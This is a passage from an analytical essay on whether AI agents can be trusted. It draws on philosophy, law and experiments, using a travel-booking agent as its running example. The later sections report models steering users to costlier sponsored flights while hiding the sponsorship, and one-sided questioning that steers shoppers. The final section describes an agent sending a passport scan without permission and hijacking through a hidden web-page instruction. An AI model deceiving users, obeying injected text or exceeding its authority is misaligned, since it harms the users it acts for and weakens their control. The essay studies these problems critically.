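4. AI cannot act out of goodwill, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it.
5. AI cannot act on a normative commitment, because that requires a party that understands what someone has entrusted to it and can take the blame for failing.
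6. AI cannot betray anyone, because only full moral agents can.
7. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it. Since nothing can be worthy of trust unless someone could trust it, AI cannot be trustworthy either.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Some philosophers hold a "rational" account of trust, on which trusting someone is just predicting that she will do what is expected of her, whatever her motives. Ryan agrees that AI can meet that standard, but he thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also follows Onora O'Neill in arguing that trust can go beyond the evidence, as when people sign a peace treaty with a side that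 has broken its word before.

The employer example is persuasive about employers, but less so about services. Suppose the travel agent's provider refuses hotel commissions only because it fears a regulator. Many travellers would be content with that as long as the fear lasted, and would say they trusted the company. Some philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance also disagree with Ryan here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Urban Walker thinks that trusting people means expecting them to act as they should, and that a trustworthy person may act out of fear of penalties.

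Ryan discusses betrayal using Herman Tavani's thought experiment about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani tells the robot to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, and it refuses. Tavani says he felt let down, but that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the robot was not free to do otherwise. Ryan concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust and was entitled only to feel disappointed.

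Ryan's practical concern is that calling an AI system trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to blame the system when something goes wrong. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car had made its own decision. He recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and asking whether the organisations behind it are trustworthy. This recommendation could be sound even if his definition of trust is too narrow.

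Ryan's conclusion is also less of a problem than it seems. His reliable AI could still count as trustworthy if the word only means that it is sensible to depend on the agent for a task. The harder case is an agent that reliably books acceptable hotels that pay the agent's provider a commission. Ryan can say that the traveller relied on the agent and trusted the company, which betrayed her. This describes well what went wrong without requiring a machine to have motives.

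### Ordinary talk of trusting things

People say that they trust a map application to find the fastest route, or don't trust a phone battery to last through a run. Viehoff describes three accounts on which they are not making a mistake. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will work, so a climber can trust a rope. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe a "simple trust", in which someone relies on a system and plans to keep doing so without seeking more information about its abilities. Philip Nickel thinks people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, though they still direct any blame at its designer.

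Nickel's version fits the travel agent best because the traveller gives it discretion over which hotel to book, which she never gives an alarm clock. Under Nguyen's and Ferrario's versions, she trusts the agent if she has stopped reading the confirmations, while a colleague who checks every booking only relies on it. These versions also imply that the people of Königsberg trusted Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, contrary to Baier's verdict.

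Viehoff asks which concept of trust would be most useful, since he doesn't think intuitions about such cases can settle the matter. He thinks either concept would do if everyone used the same one and knew what it meant. In practice people mean different things by the word, and critics worry that companies benefit from this because talk of trusting AI encourages people to accept it without supervision. Viehoff replies that a narrow concept has its own drawback, since people who can't properly trust an AI system can't properly distrust it either.

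That drawback seems minor if the user knows where the problem lies. A traveller who may not say that she distrusts her agent can still say that it is unreliable, or that she distrusts its provider. But if the agent keeps booking strange hotels and she doesn't know why, the cause might be a fault, a hidden commission or an attacker, and "I don't trust it" is a reasonable thing to say until she finds out.

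*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons for keeping the word "trust". People often experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know they are dealing with a machine. AI systems are also too opaque and unpredictable for the word "reliance" to fit, because the paper's definition of reliance implies a law-like regularity.

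Both replies to Ryan are weak. He agrees that people have the attitude but thinks they have misplaced it. An old rope bridge is unpredictable too. Manzini and colleagues concede that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone. The point about experience still matters, because someone who feels she is talking to a friend may tell the agent things she would otherwise tell only a friend.

### Trusting the people behind the agent

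Ryan's argument leaves people free to trust an AI system's developers, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) used ethnographic observation to study breast cancer screening and cancer treatment planning. They argue that research on trustworthy AI usually considers one user and one system, and so overlooks how much people's reasoning about trust depends on the accountability of the organisation around them. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people subject to AI-assisted decisions. Other people influenced the interviewees' trust more than the system's features did.

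Fourteen interviews can't show how common this is, and neither study concerns agents that act alone. A hospital patient can question the staff around her, while the traveller deals with an app. The studies also describe how people come to trust, not whether that trust is justified. Still, if people judge AI partly by who is responsible for it, better software alone may not persuade them to trust it.

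Moving trust from the agent to its provider raises another philosophical problem. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley doubted that people can trust groups, mainly because the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't carry over to them. If she was right, the traveller merely relies on the company too. This is surprising because Hawley tied trust to commitments, and companies regularly make commitments that courts enforce. Ryan notes that some philosophers think people can trust an organisation itself, while others think they are trusting its members. On either view, someone can be held responsible for a broken promise.

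### Interpersonal and social trust

Bruce Schneier (2025), a security writer (not Fred Schneider, cited earlier), avoids much of this dispute in *AI and Trust* by separating two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust concerns what someone is like as a person, and rests on morals and reputation. Social trust, the ability to depend on strangers, concerns reliability and predictability, and rests on laws and on technologies that constrain behaviour. A person who asks a friend to take a parcel across town relies on interpersonal trust, while a person who pays the post office relies on social trust. Only social trust can support a global delivery company, because nobody can know all the couriers.

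His other example is taxi driving, which used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the United States. He credits Uber with changing that, because driver and passenger are both under constant surveillance and both want good ratings. The ratings complicate his classification a little, since it places reputation under interpersonal trust. But Uber has turned reputation into a technology that works between people who will never meet again, and something similar would presumably have to happen for AI agents.

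Schneier agrees with Ryan about what AI is. He thinks that people make a "category error" when they treat a corporation as a friend, that they will make the same error with AI, and that a human is always responsible for what an AI system does. But he considers what Ryan calls mere reliance to be a real kind of trust, one that large societies depend on. He thinks companies will not provide this trust unprompted, so governments have to pass laws that restrict the people and corporations controlling AI, with penalties large enough to matter.

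Ryan's "reliable AI" lacks that emphasis on enforcement. An agent's good record is a reason to expect more good bookings only if the provider keeps running it the same way. A law against secret commissions, enforced by inspectors, gives the traveller a reason to expect the provider to do so even when it would profit from a change. Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers call this kind of assured reliance "confidence". For example, a hospital patient can be confident in a doctor she has never met because of professional norms and certification. These philosophers recommend confidence over trust where the other party's interests may conflict with one's own, as they do for a traveller and a company that could sell her bookings.

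Schneier's social trust is therefore a better answer to Ryan than the other replies, because it requires no goodwill and leaves responsibility with people. But the traveller can't use it to judge whether her trust in a particular agent is justified, since laws may be weak or badly enforced, and a lawful system can still be incompetent.

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock describe a dilemma for any such account. If only full agents can be trustworthy, talk of trustworthy AI is nonsense, but if anything dependable can be, trustworthiness is just reliability and even a hammer has it. They look for a middle way in trust between people and institutions. On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. However, they apply this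 only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for some treatment, such as a loan, which excludes the travel agent.

### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, base trust on a contract instead of goodwill. A contract is any behaviour the user expects of the system, and an AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to the contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Trust requires some risk, so someone who asks a model a question she already knows the answer to isn't trusting it.

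Trustworthiness is therefore relative to a particular contract. The travel agent may be trustworthy to "book the dates I ask for" and untrustworthy to "keep my passport scan private". A model may also fulfil a contract on familiar cases and break it on unusual ones. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model does better on some groups of applicants than on others, a loan officer can tell when to believe it, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. An agent that misreads dates only when they are in numerals, such as "5/6", is similarly more useful to a traveller who knows this than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

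Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system became better or worse at keeping the contract. If she trusts a model because it has an attractive interface, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because she would still trust a bad model with the same interface. Her trust may turn out well anyway, since well-funded companies tend to build both good interfaces and good models.

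The travel agent's provider could secretly swap in a worse model in several ways. The table shows whether a traveller who reads her confirmations and bank statements would notice each one.

| Contract | Would her trust change if the agent stopped keeping it? |
|---|---|
| Book the right dates | Yes, because she compares the confirmation with the conference website |
| Spend no more than 900 euros | Yes, because she sees the payments |
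| Never send the passport scan to a stranger | Probably not, unless somebody misuses it and she traces the leak |
| Choose the hotel it would have chosen without a commission | No, because the hotel looks acceptable either way |

The traveller's trust is warranted only for the first two contracts, even if the agent keeps all four. This helps with the earlier disagreement over whether a definition of trustworthiness should require evidence. An agent that works faultlessly but that nobody can check is trustworthy to its contracts, because it can keep them. The traveller's trust is defective, because it has no connection to what the agent does. Schneider's demand for a compelling basis then becomes a condition on trust instead of a third part of trustworthiness.

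It matters whether a user has good reason to trust an agent with her passport scan, even if the agent does keep it private. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient who trusts a good medical AI system merely because it is convenient. He gets sound advice, as he would from a good doctor he trusted because she was a remote friend of his sister-in-law. But someone who chooses advisers this way will sooner or later choose a bad one, and his way of choosing won't help him recognize it.

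"Warranted" in this causal sense differs slightly from "justified", although the two usually go together. Suppose the provider of an untrustworthy agent forges a convincing audit report. A traveller who reads the report and trusts the agent is justified, because she has good evidence. But her trust is unwarranted, because the agent has no trustworthiness that could have caused it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the system actually reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. It can rest on an expert's opinion, results from actual use, or a set of test cases, but only if the evaluation is trustworthy, meaning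 that only a system able to keep the contract could pass it.

The traveller could gain intrinsic trust by learning that the agent ranks hotels by price and walking time to the venue, as she would. She would need the agent's actual reasoning, rather than a plausible explanation written afterwards. She can gain extrinsic trust in its handling of dates and prices from her own trips, but she needs someone else's tests to trust how it handles passport scans and commissions.

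The contract account turns safety and security into specific promises that someone can test, such as "never obey text on a web page". Loyalty can also be one of these promises, as with the promise about hotels. The account also covers whether the user's trust depends on the agent keeping its promises, which safety and security tests of the agent don't address.

The account has a gap where agents are most useful. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone discussing trust in AI should make the contract explicit, but the traveller never told her agent not to email her manager because she didn't foresee that it might. A general clause such as "do nothing I would object to" would be hard to test. It also matters who drafts the contract. If the provider promises only "a well-reviewed hotel within budget", the 240-euro room fulfils that promise, so the agent is trustworthy under a contract that doesn't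 protect her.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, fill part of that gap by asking about the developer as well as the assistant. They say that a trustworthy assistant is *competent*, meaning it can do what it is supposed to do, and *aligned*, meaning it fits the user's values and interests. In their view, this requires developers who are competent to build such an assistant and whose motives and commitments lead them to align it with users. The travel agent could therefore fail in four ways.

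| Condition | A failure |
|---|---|
| The agent is competent | It reads "5/6" as 6 May and books the wrong month |
| The agent is aligned with the traveller | It has learned to prefer hotels with attractive photographs to hotels near the venue, although its provider never intended this |
| The provider is competent | It has never tested the agent on European dates |
| The provider is willing to align the agent with the traveller | It takes commissions and builds the agent to favour the hotels that pay them |

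The two alignment failures could produce the same booking, a hotel on the far side of town, but they call for different responses. If the photographs are to blame, a bug report may be enough, because the traveller and the provider want the same thing. Reporting a bug is useless if the commission is to blame, since the agent is doing what its provider intended. Manzini and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a user regards her assistant as a friend who books holidays to her taste, but the assistant favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

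Competence overlaps heavily with safety and reliability, and also with security, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction has failed to do what it is supposed to do. The account goes beyond safety and security mostly in its alignment conditions, especially those about the provider's motives. This also explains how an account of trust that doesn't require goodwill can include loyalty. The agent doesn't have to care about the traveller, as long as the people who decide how it chooses hotels have reasons to serve her.

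Manzini and colleagues consider trust justified when a person has good reasons, given the evidence available to her, to believe that the other party is trustworthy. They ask for evidence at three levels because none is sufficient alone. Developers can test the assistant and design it not to encourage false impressions. But they can't foresee every use, and a well-designed assistant may still belong to a company with conflicting interests, so they should also show that their organisational practices deserve trust. A company's account of itself isn't neutral, so outside bodies should check it. Most users will never read a test report, so in practice they will depend heavily on those outside bodies.

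Manzini and colleagues partly acknowledge an oddity in this programme. Trust matters when people are uncertain, and evidence reduces uncertainty, so the more evidence the traveller has, the less she needs to trust the agent. If she could watch every step and reverse any payment, she would hardly need trust at all. But she uses an agent because she doesn't want to watch every step. Evidence can make it reasonable for her not to watch, but she still has to trust the agent with the steps she doesn't see.

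"Aligned with the user's values and interests" is also too simple a standard. Her values and interests may conflict, as when she asks for a cheap connection that will probably make her miss the conference. Other people have interests too. If she wants the agent to invent complaints to obtain refunds, an agent that complies is aligned with her but harms hotels. Ryan makes a similar point about people. A trustworthy friend does not obey blindly, and may break a confidence if the secret is that someone has a politician locked in his basement.

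### Agents that plan and make commitments

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. The travel agent doesn't fit this division well. Its job is limited, but it works out its own steps, and the model inside it may also be used to write software and discuss tax law. In 2024, Manzini and colleagues wrote that highly capable assistants that act for users across many domains did not yet exist, and called their own approach speculative. Companies now sell agents that act for users, so some of Ryan's premises may no longer hold.

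One of Ryan's supporting claims looks dated. He describes an AI system's emotional reactions as "a pre-defined and programmed response" and says that artificial agents follow criteria and rules from their design, but a system that has learned from examples can respond in ways that nobody wrote down. His premise about goodwill doesn't depend on this claim, though. An agent may rebook a cancelled flight ingeniously without caring whether the traveller gets home, so anyone who thinks AI systems do have feelings needs evidence other than their ability to plan.

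Planning matters more on accounts that define trust in terms of responsiveness. On Jones's later definition, which Donati quotes, a trustworthy person is competent and would treat someone's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Suppose the traveller tells her agent that she is giving the opening talk at nine and cannot be late. The agent passes over the cheapest flight, which lands that morning, and pays 40 euros more to get her there the night before. Unlike a shelf, it has changed its plan because of what she is counting on. Philosophers can dispute whether the agent finds her need "compelling" or merely processes a sentence about it, but those who deny that the agent can be trustworthy now have to explain why that difference matters.

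"Commitment" has two meanings here. Manzini and colleagues describe two assistants competing for the same service, such as a concert booking site, where one gains an advantage by credibly committing to a course of action first and forcing the other to settle for less. This kind of commitment works because others can predict what the assistant will do, so it is a matter of reliance, and nobody need feel betrayed if the prediction fails. In Hawley's sense, someone who breaks a commitment has done something wrong.

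Suppose the agent assures the traveller that it will stay under 900 euros and then spends 1,100. On Hawley's account, the traveller could arguably have trusted it, because trust doesn't depend on motives, a role can confer a commitment, and this agent's role is to act for the traveller. Hawley excluded inanimate objects from trust, but this agent, unlike a shelf, gives assurances and can adjust its plan to keep them. Such an agent therefore weakens the claim that a lack of feelings is enough to rule AI out as an object of trust.

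It weakens Ryan's premise about responsibility much less. The traveller has a complaint, but the agent loses nothing by apologising and has no money to repay her. Only the provider can answer for the promise the agent worded, because the provider can refund the 200 euros and correct the fault, and could lose her business if it refuses.

Ryan's practical concern is also stronger when agents make promises. If an agent tells a hotel that a traveller will stay four nights when she asked for three, the hotel may turn away another guest. Someone other than the agent has to pay for the fourth night, but the traveller never agreed to it, and the provider may say that the agent decided on it alone.

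## Whose interests does the agent serve?

When a traveller lets an agent choose her hotel, a hidden commission may lead it to serve its provider's interests as well as hers. Tests for accidents and attacks can miss this because the agent is doing what its provider intended.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who knows more about how the work is going and has his own interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses this theory and the common law of agency to describe problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty in AI agents. All three problems arise with the travel agent. It may compare two hundred hotels while the traveller sees one confirmation, she lets it choose, and its provider may profit from the choice.

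Unlike a human travel agent who takes a bribe, an AI agent doesn't keep the money, so the conflict of interest is between the traveller and the company that writes the agent's instructions and collects the commission. A bonus for good bookings might keep a human agent honest, but with an AI agent the bonus would have to go to the company. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents as they do on people, because AI agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

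### A booking that costs 240 euros

Suppose two Lisbon hotels are equally comfortable and equally close to the conference. One has no connection with the provider, while the other is a partner that pays the provider 15 per cent of the room price.

| | Independent hotel | Partner hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Three nights | 3 × 160 = 480 euros | 3 × 240 = 720 euros |
| Return flight | 150 euros | 150 euros |
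| Total for the traveller | 630 euros | 870 euros |
| Commission for the provider | 0 euros | 108 euros |

The agent books the partner hotel, leaving the traveller 240 euros worse off and the provider 108 euros better off. Nothing has broken and nobody has attacked anything. The agent has also stayed within its authority, so this problem is different from that of an agent doing things its user never permitted. The traveller's 900-euro bank limit doesn't help, because the total is 870 euros. Her budget even puts her at a disadvantage, because the provider can use it to judge how much it can take without causing a complaint.

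The same booking would be loyal if the traveller had wanted the partner hotel's rooftop pool enough to pay 240 euros for it, so the booking alone can't show disloyalty. Repeating the request is also a weak test. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI chatbots, notes that repeated requests can return different products anyway. A provider with access to thousands of bookings could see a pattern that no single traveller could.

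### Schneier on double agents

Schneier, the security writer, thinks much of the internet already works this way. People treat online services as their agents, but the services are "double agents" that also work secretly for their corporate owners. He expects AI assistants to be worse for three reasons. They converse, which makes a hidden agenda harder to notice. They may become so powerful that people have no real choice about using them. And a good personal assistant needs more information about its user than her email provider or phone has.

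This charge applies only if the agent hides its conflict of interest. If an agent began by saying "partner hotels pay us, and I will show you those first", users could treat it as a salesman, which most people know how to do.

Schneier's definition of trustworthy AI has three main parts. First, people understand how the AI behaves, including its limitations, training and biases, and somebody has corrected for the biases. Second, it works in the user's interest and won't secretly betray her to someone else. Third, it is secure against hacking. The second part explicitly requires loyalty, which Fred Schneider's three conditions did not. The first part is very demanding if "understand" means being able to explain each decision, because nobody can do that for a large AI model. A more reasonable requirement is enough understanding to predict when the agent will fail its user.

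Schneier also uses "integrity" more broadly than security engineers usually do. Besides improper alterations, he includes the quality and completeness of data and code, from the data's collection to its deletion, and he counts innocent mistakes as breaches. On this view, an undo button is an integrity system, and so is a reboot that returns a computer to a known good state. If the travel agent misreads "5/6" and books the wrong month, that is an integrity failure, just as it would be if a hidden line on a web page had changed the date.

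This is a sensible way to group accidents with attacks, since the traveller misses her conference in both cases. But it doesn't cover the partner hotel, where every price the agent used was correct and nobody tampered with anything. An agent can list both hotels accurately and still recommend the wrong one, though its shortlist would arguably be incomplete if it left out the independent hotel. Schneier deals with commissions separately. He told an audience in Toronto, "If you want trustworthy AI, you need trustworthy AI controllers," and he would use regulation to align companies' incentives with those of their users.

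### Experiments with sponsored options

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the travel case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, included a request, but not a requirement, to prioritise those airlines. A user asked for a recommendation, and the model chose between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

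Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it in 64.1% of trials when the user seemed well off and 48.6% when the user seemed poor. In a second test, the user asked to book an airline that was not a sponsor, and models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the alternative, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

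*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment only shows models following instructions, which is normally good. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthier user may well prefer a premium airline. Both points are fair, and the experiment can't show that any company steers its customers. But it does show that steering them would take little effort, since a polite request in the system prompt was enough to make most of the models recommend a flight at almost twice the price.

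Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. That figure depends heavily on which AI model grades the replies, since two other graders put it at 65% and 71% for the same replies.

They also varied the commission and the user's wealth on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model responded to the request to favour sponsors and to what the user could afford much more than to the size of the commission, which supports Schneier's view that the provider is the party to watch.

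Telling a model to be loyal does not reliably solve the problem. In Maier and colleagues' test, an instruction to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put the user first.

A request from the user worked much better. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate in the ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table may account for less of this drop than the title suggests, because telling the models only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%. This approach is also easier to use for flights than for hotels, because the traveller wants a good hotel, not the cheapest one. An agent that does its own searching also decides which hotels go into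 the table.

Conflicts can also come from the shop instead of the provider. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated store that put its preferred products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the results. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time without the sponsored slots and 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from none in 60 trials to 48. The agent made these poor choices without any wrongdoing by the provider.

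*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) varied the layout of shopping pages and found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents somewhat less likely to choose a product. A place in the top row usually made them more likely to choose it, and an "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect. The badge mattered far less when the researchers told the agent to ignore position and prioritise price. A store might therefore influence agents more by endorsing a product than by advertising it.

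A conflict of interest doesn't require a sponsor. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used the coding agent Claude Code to combine the answers of five companies' models, with one model as chairman. The agent always chose Claude as chairman. This is only an anecdote, and the choice might reflect familiarity more than commercial design, but an agent can favour its company's products without the company telling it to.

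### Steering by question, and steering people

Suppose the traveller cares most about a short walk to the venue. The partner hotel has the better pool, the independent hotel is closer to the venue, and both serve the same breakfast. An agent promoting the partner hotel can ask, "Which matters more to you, the pool or the breakfast?" She truthfully says the pool, and the agent recommends the partner hotel without asking about the walk.

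Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an agent could steer simulated shoppers through its choice of questions. One model asked a question, and a second step chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. A mild commercial instruction did not change this rate, but an instruction to ask one-sided questions raised it to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers, although it also found that the questions failed to cover the trade-off. An auditor who only compared the shopper's answers with the recommendation would find nothing wrong. The test was small and used invented preferences and products, and its null result for the mild instruction is a reason not to assume that any commercial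 motive will corrupt any model.

People are not good at noticing persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. They measured detection as the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

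| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement in the chat made little difference, so the danger came mostly from the conversation, as Schneier predicted. But the study doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so, unlike the partner hotel, they were no worse or more expensive on average.

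### Remedies for divided loyalty

**Fiduciary duties.** Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes the same standard for conversational AI, which currently has no such duty. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing, which means profiting at the client's expense without her consent. An agent held to this standard would have to disclose any conflict of interest, eliminate it, or decline to advise.

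*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that, under agency law, secret instructions in a system prompt could breach the duty of loyalty, and all the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal. By that rule, the 108-euro commission belongs to the traveller. If the provider gave it to her, she would still be 132 euros worse off than at the independent hotel, but the provider would no longer have a reason to send her to the partner.

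Erickson argues that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the software, which answers the objection that software can't owe anyone a duty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies say AI is too complex for them to guarantee its loyalty, they have made a case against deploying it. That conclusion is too hasty, because a company can stop taking commissions and stop writing instructions to favour partners without understanding how its model works. If the agent still favours one hotel chain for reasons nobody can find, that is closer to an honest mistake, which Erickson says fiduciaries may make. The duty is practical as long as it mainly governs what the company does.

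**Disclosure** is cheaper and intrudes less on business, but Salvi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it works. The warning and labels in their study reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A disclosure may work better if it includes a price, such as "this hotel pays us 108 euros, and a similar one costs you 240 euros less". Someone must also read the disclosure before the agent pays, but the traveller delegated the booking to avoid that kind of work.

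In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), Schneier proposes keeping each person's personal data in a store they own, separate from the AI systems that use it. The store would take in data from many sources and supply it to many models. It would be secure and easy to use, and it could prove that the data was accurate. Its owner would decide who saw which parts and could check later who had looked. Schneier works on such a system at a company called Inrupt, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

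A store like this would let the traveller correct a wrong home address or an old dietary preference. Schneier also says that an AI system can't easily manipulate a user who sees what data it is using. This is less convincing, because an agent with perfect information about the traveller can still book the partner hotel. More information may even hurt her, since *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer how much a buyer will pay from the way her agent describes her. The best argument for the store is that it makes switching agents easier, because a traveller who owns her travel history can take it to a rival.

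**Public models.** Schneier wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build models that individuals can run, as a counterbalance to corporate AI. He distinguishes these from open-source models because he wants them to be politically accountable to the public, not merely open to inspection. A travel agent built on a public model would earn no commission. But it would still have to shop in stores like the one in *CAVEAT*, and a government has interests of its own, such as promoting its national airline.

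Fiduciary duties address the partner hotel case most directly because they apply to the commission itself, but someone has to enforce them. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* therefore recommends them alongside auditing, protection from surveillance, and competition between agents that work with one another's services.

### Could the market manage without new rules?

Providers also have reasons to be loyal to users. Stewart Gloster and colleagues argue that people are more likely to adopt agents they trust and to use them for important work, while agents that seem unfair lose customers and attract regulators. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to do for AI assistants what Skyscanner and Kayak did for airfares. No agent can charge much extra for long if users can get a second opinion for a fraction of a cent.

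Wu and colleagues point out that US consumer law already forbids deceptive advertising, including rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment, so a provider that hides its commissions may be breaking the law. Companies can also be held responsible for what their chatbots say, as when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

Concern for its reputation deters a provider from steering users only if people find out. Suppose the provider would lose 200 euros in future profit if the traveller left. Steering her to earn 108 euros is then worthwhile unless the chance that she discovers it and leaves is above 54%. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it also tried to hide this. At those rates, the provider would profit from steering her unless her future business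 were worth more than about 480 euros in the first case or 740 in the second. The better argument for relying on reputation is that one journalist or researcher can expose a practice that thousands of travellers missed, which is more likely if outsiders can test the agent.

The market probably works well for flights, where travelers choose mostly on price and schedule, which are easy to compare. It works less well for hotels, and badly for desperate people. Wu and colleagues had models promote payday lenders to a user in financial distress. When Maier and colleagues repeated this, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues concede that neither comparison services nor better-informed users would protect this person, who is in no position to shop around.

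### Duties to everyone else

An agent can be loyal to its user and still harm other people, for example by sending hotels invented complaints to get her refunds. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that agency usually involves a principal, an agent, and a third party the agent deals with. The paper treats agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, but doesn't recommend applying it to AI directly. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes that developers train agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action would break the law.

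That exception covers the invented complaints, which are fraud. It doesn't settle what the agent should do if she asks it to reserve refundable rooms at three hotels and cancel two on the last evening. This may be legal, but it costs two hotels a sale and may leave other visitors without rooms. Erickson would allow a fiduciary to refuse highly unethical acts as well as illegal ones, and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on others. *AI Agents and the Law* is warier of such refusals, because a developer that imposes its own idea of harmlessness may deprive the user of a benefit a human agent would have obtained for her.

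Either policy can be compatible with loyalty if the agent is open about it. If the agent tells the traveller that it will book one room but not three, she can reserve the others herself. But an agent that books one room and falsely reports that the other hotels were full has deceived her, even if it did so for the hotels' sake and its provider earned nothing.

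## What if the agent itself oversteps its authority?

The agent that books the partner hotel serves its provider but stays within its authority. An agent can also overstep its authority by pursuing exactly what its user wants through means she never permitted.

Suppose the traveller has told her agent to ask before it sends her passport scan to anyone. While she is asleep, it sends the scan to a hotel in Lisbon. This could have happened in three ways.

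| Route | Why the agent sends the scan | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It confuses this hotel with another whose request she approved | Checking the recipient against the approval |
| Hijacking | A hidden line on the hotel's web page tells visiting agents to send it | Keeping text from web pages separate from instructions |
| Overstepping | The hotel holds its last cheap room only for guests who send identification, and she isn't awake to ask | Training the agent to stop when it lacks permission, or locking the file |

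The agent that oversteps has not misread anything or been tricked, though the email it sends may be identical to one sent in those cases. Even if it got the user the best room in Lisbon, she can still object because she had kept that decision for herself.

Security terms fit overstepping badly because they describe threats from an adversary, usually an outsider. An adversary directs the hijacked agent, but the agent that oversteps is using access its user gave it to pursue the goal she set. The closest security concept is the insider threat, such as a National Security Agency employee who sells cryptographic keys. That employee betrays his employer for his own ends, while the travel agent is only trying to get the traveller her room. A filter that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't catch this overstepping, because there are no hidden instructions to detect.

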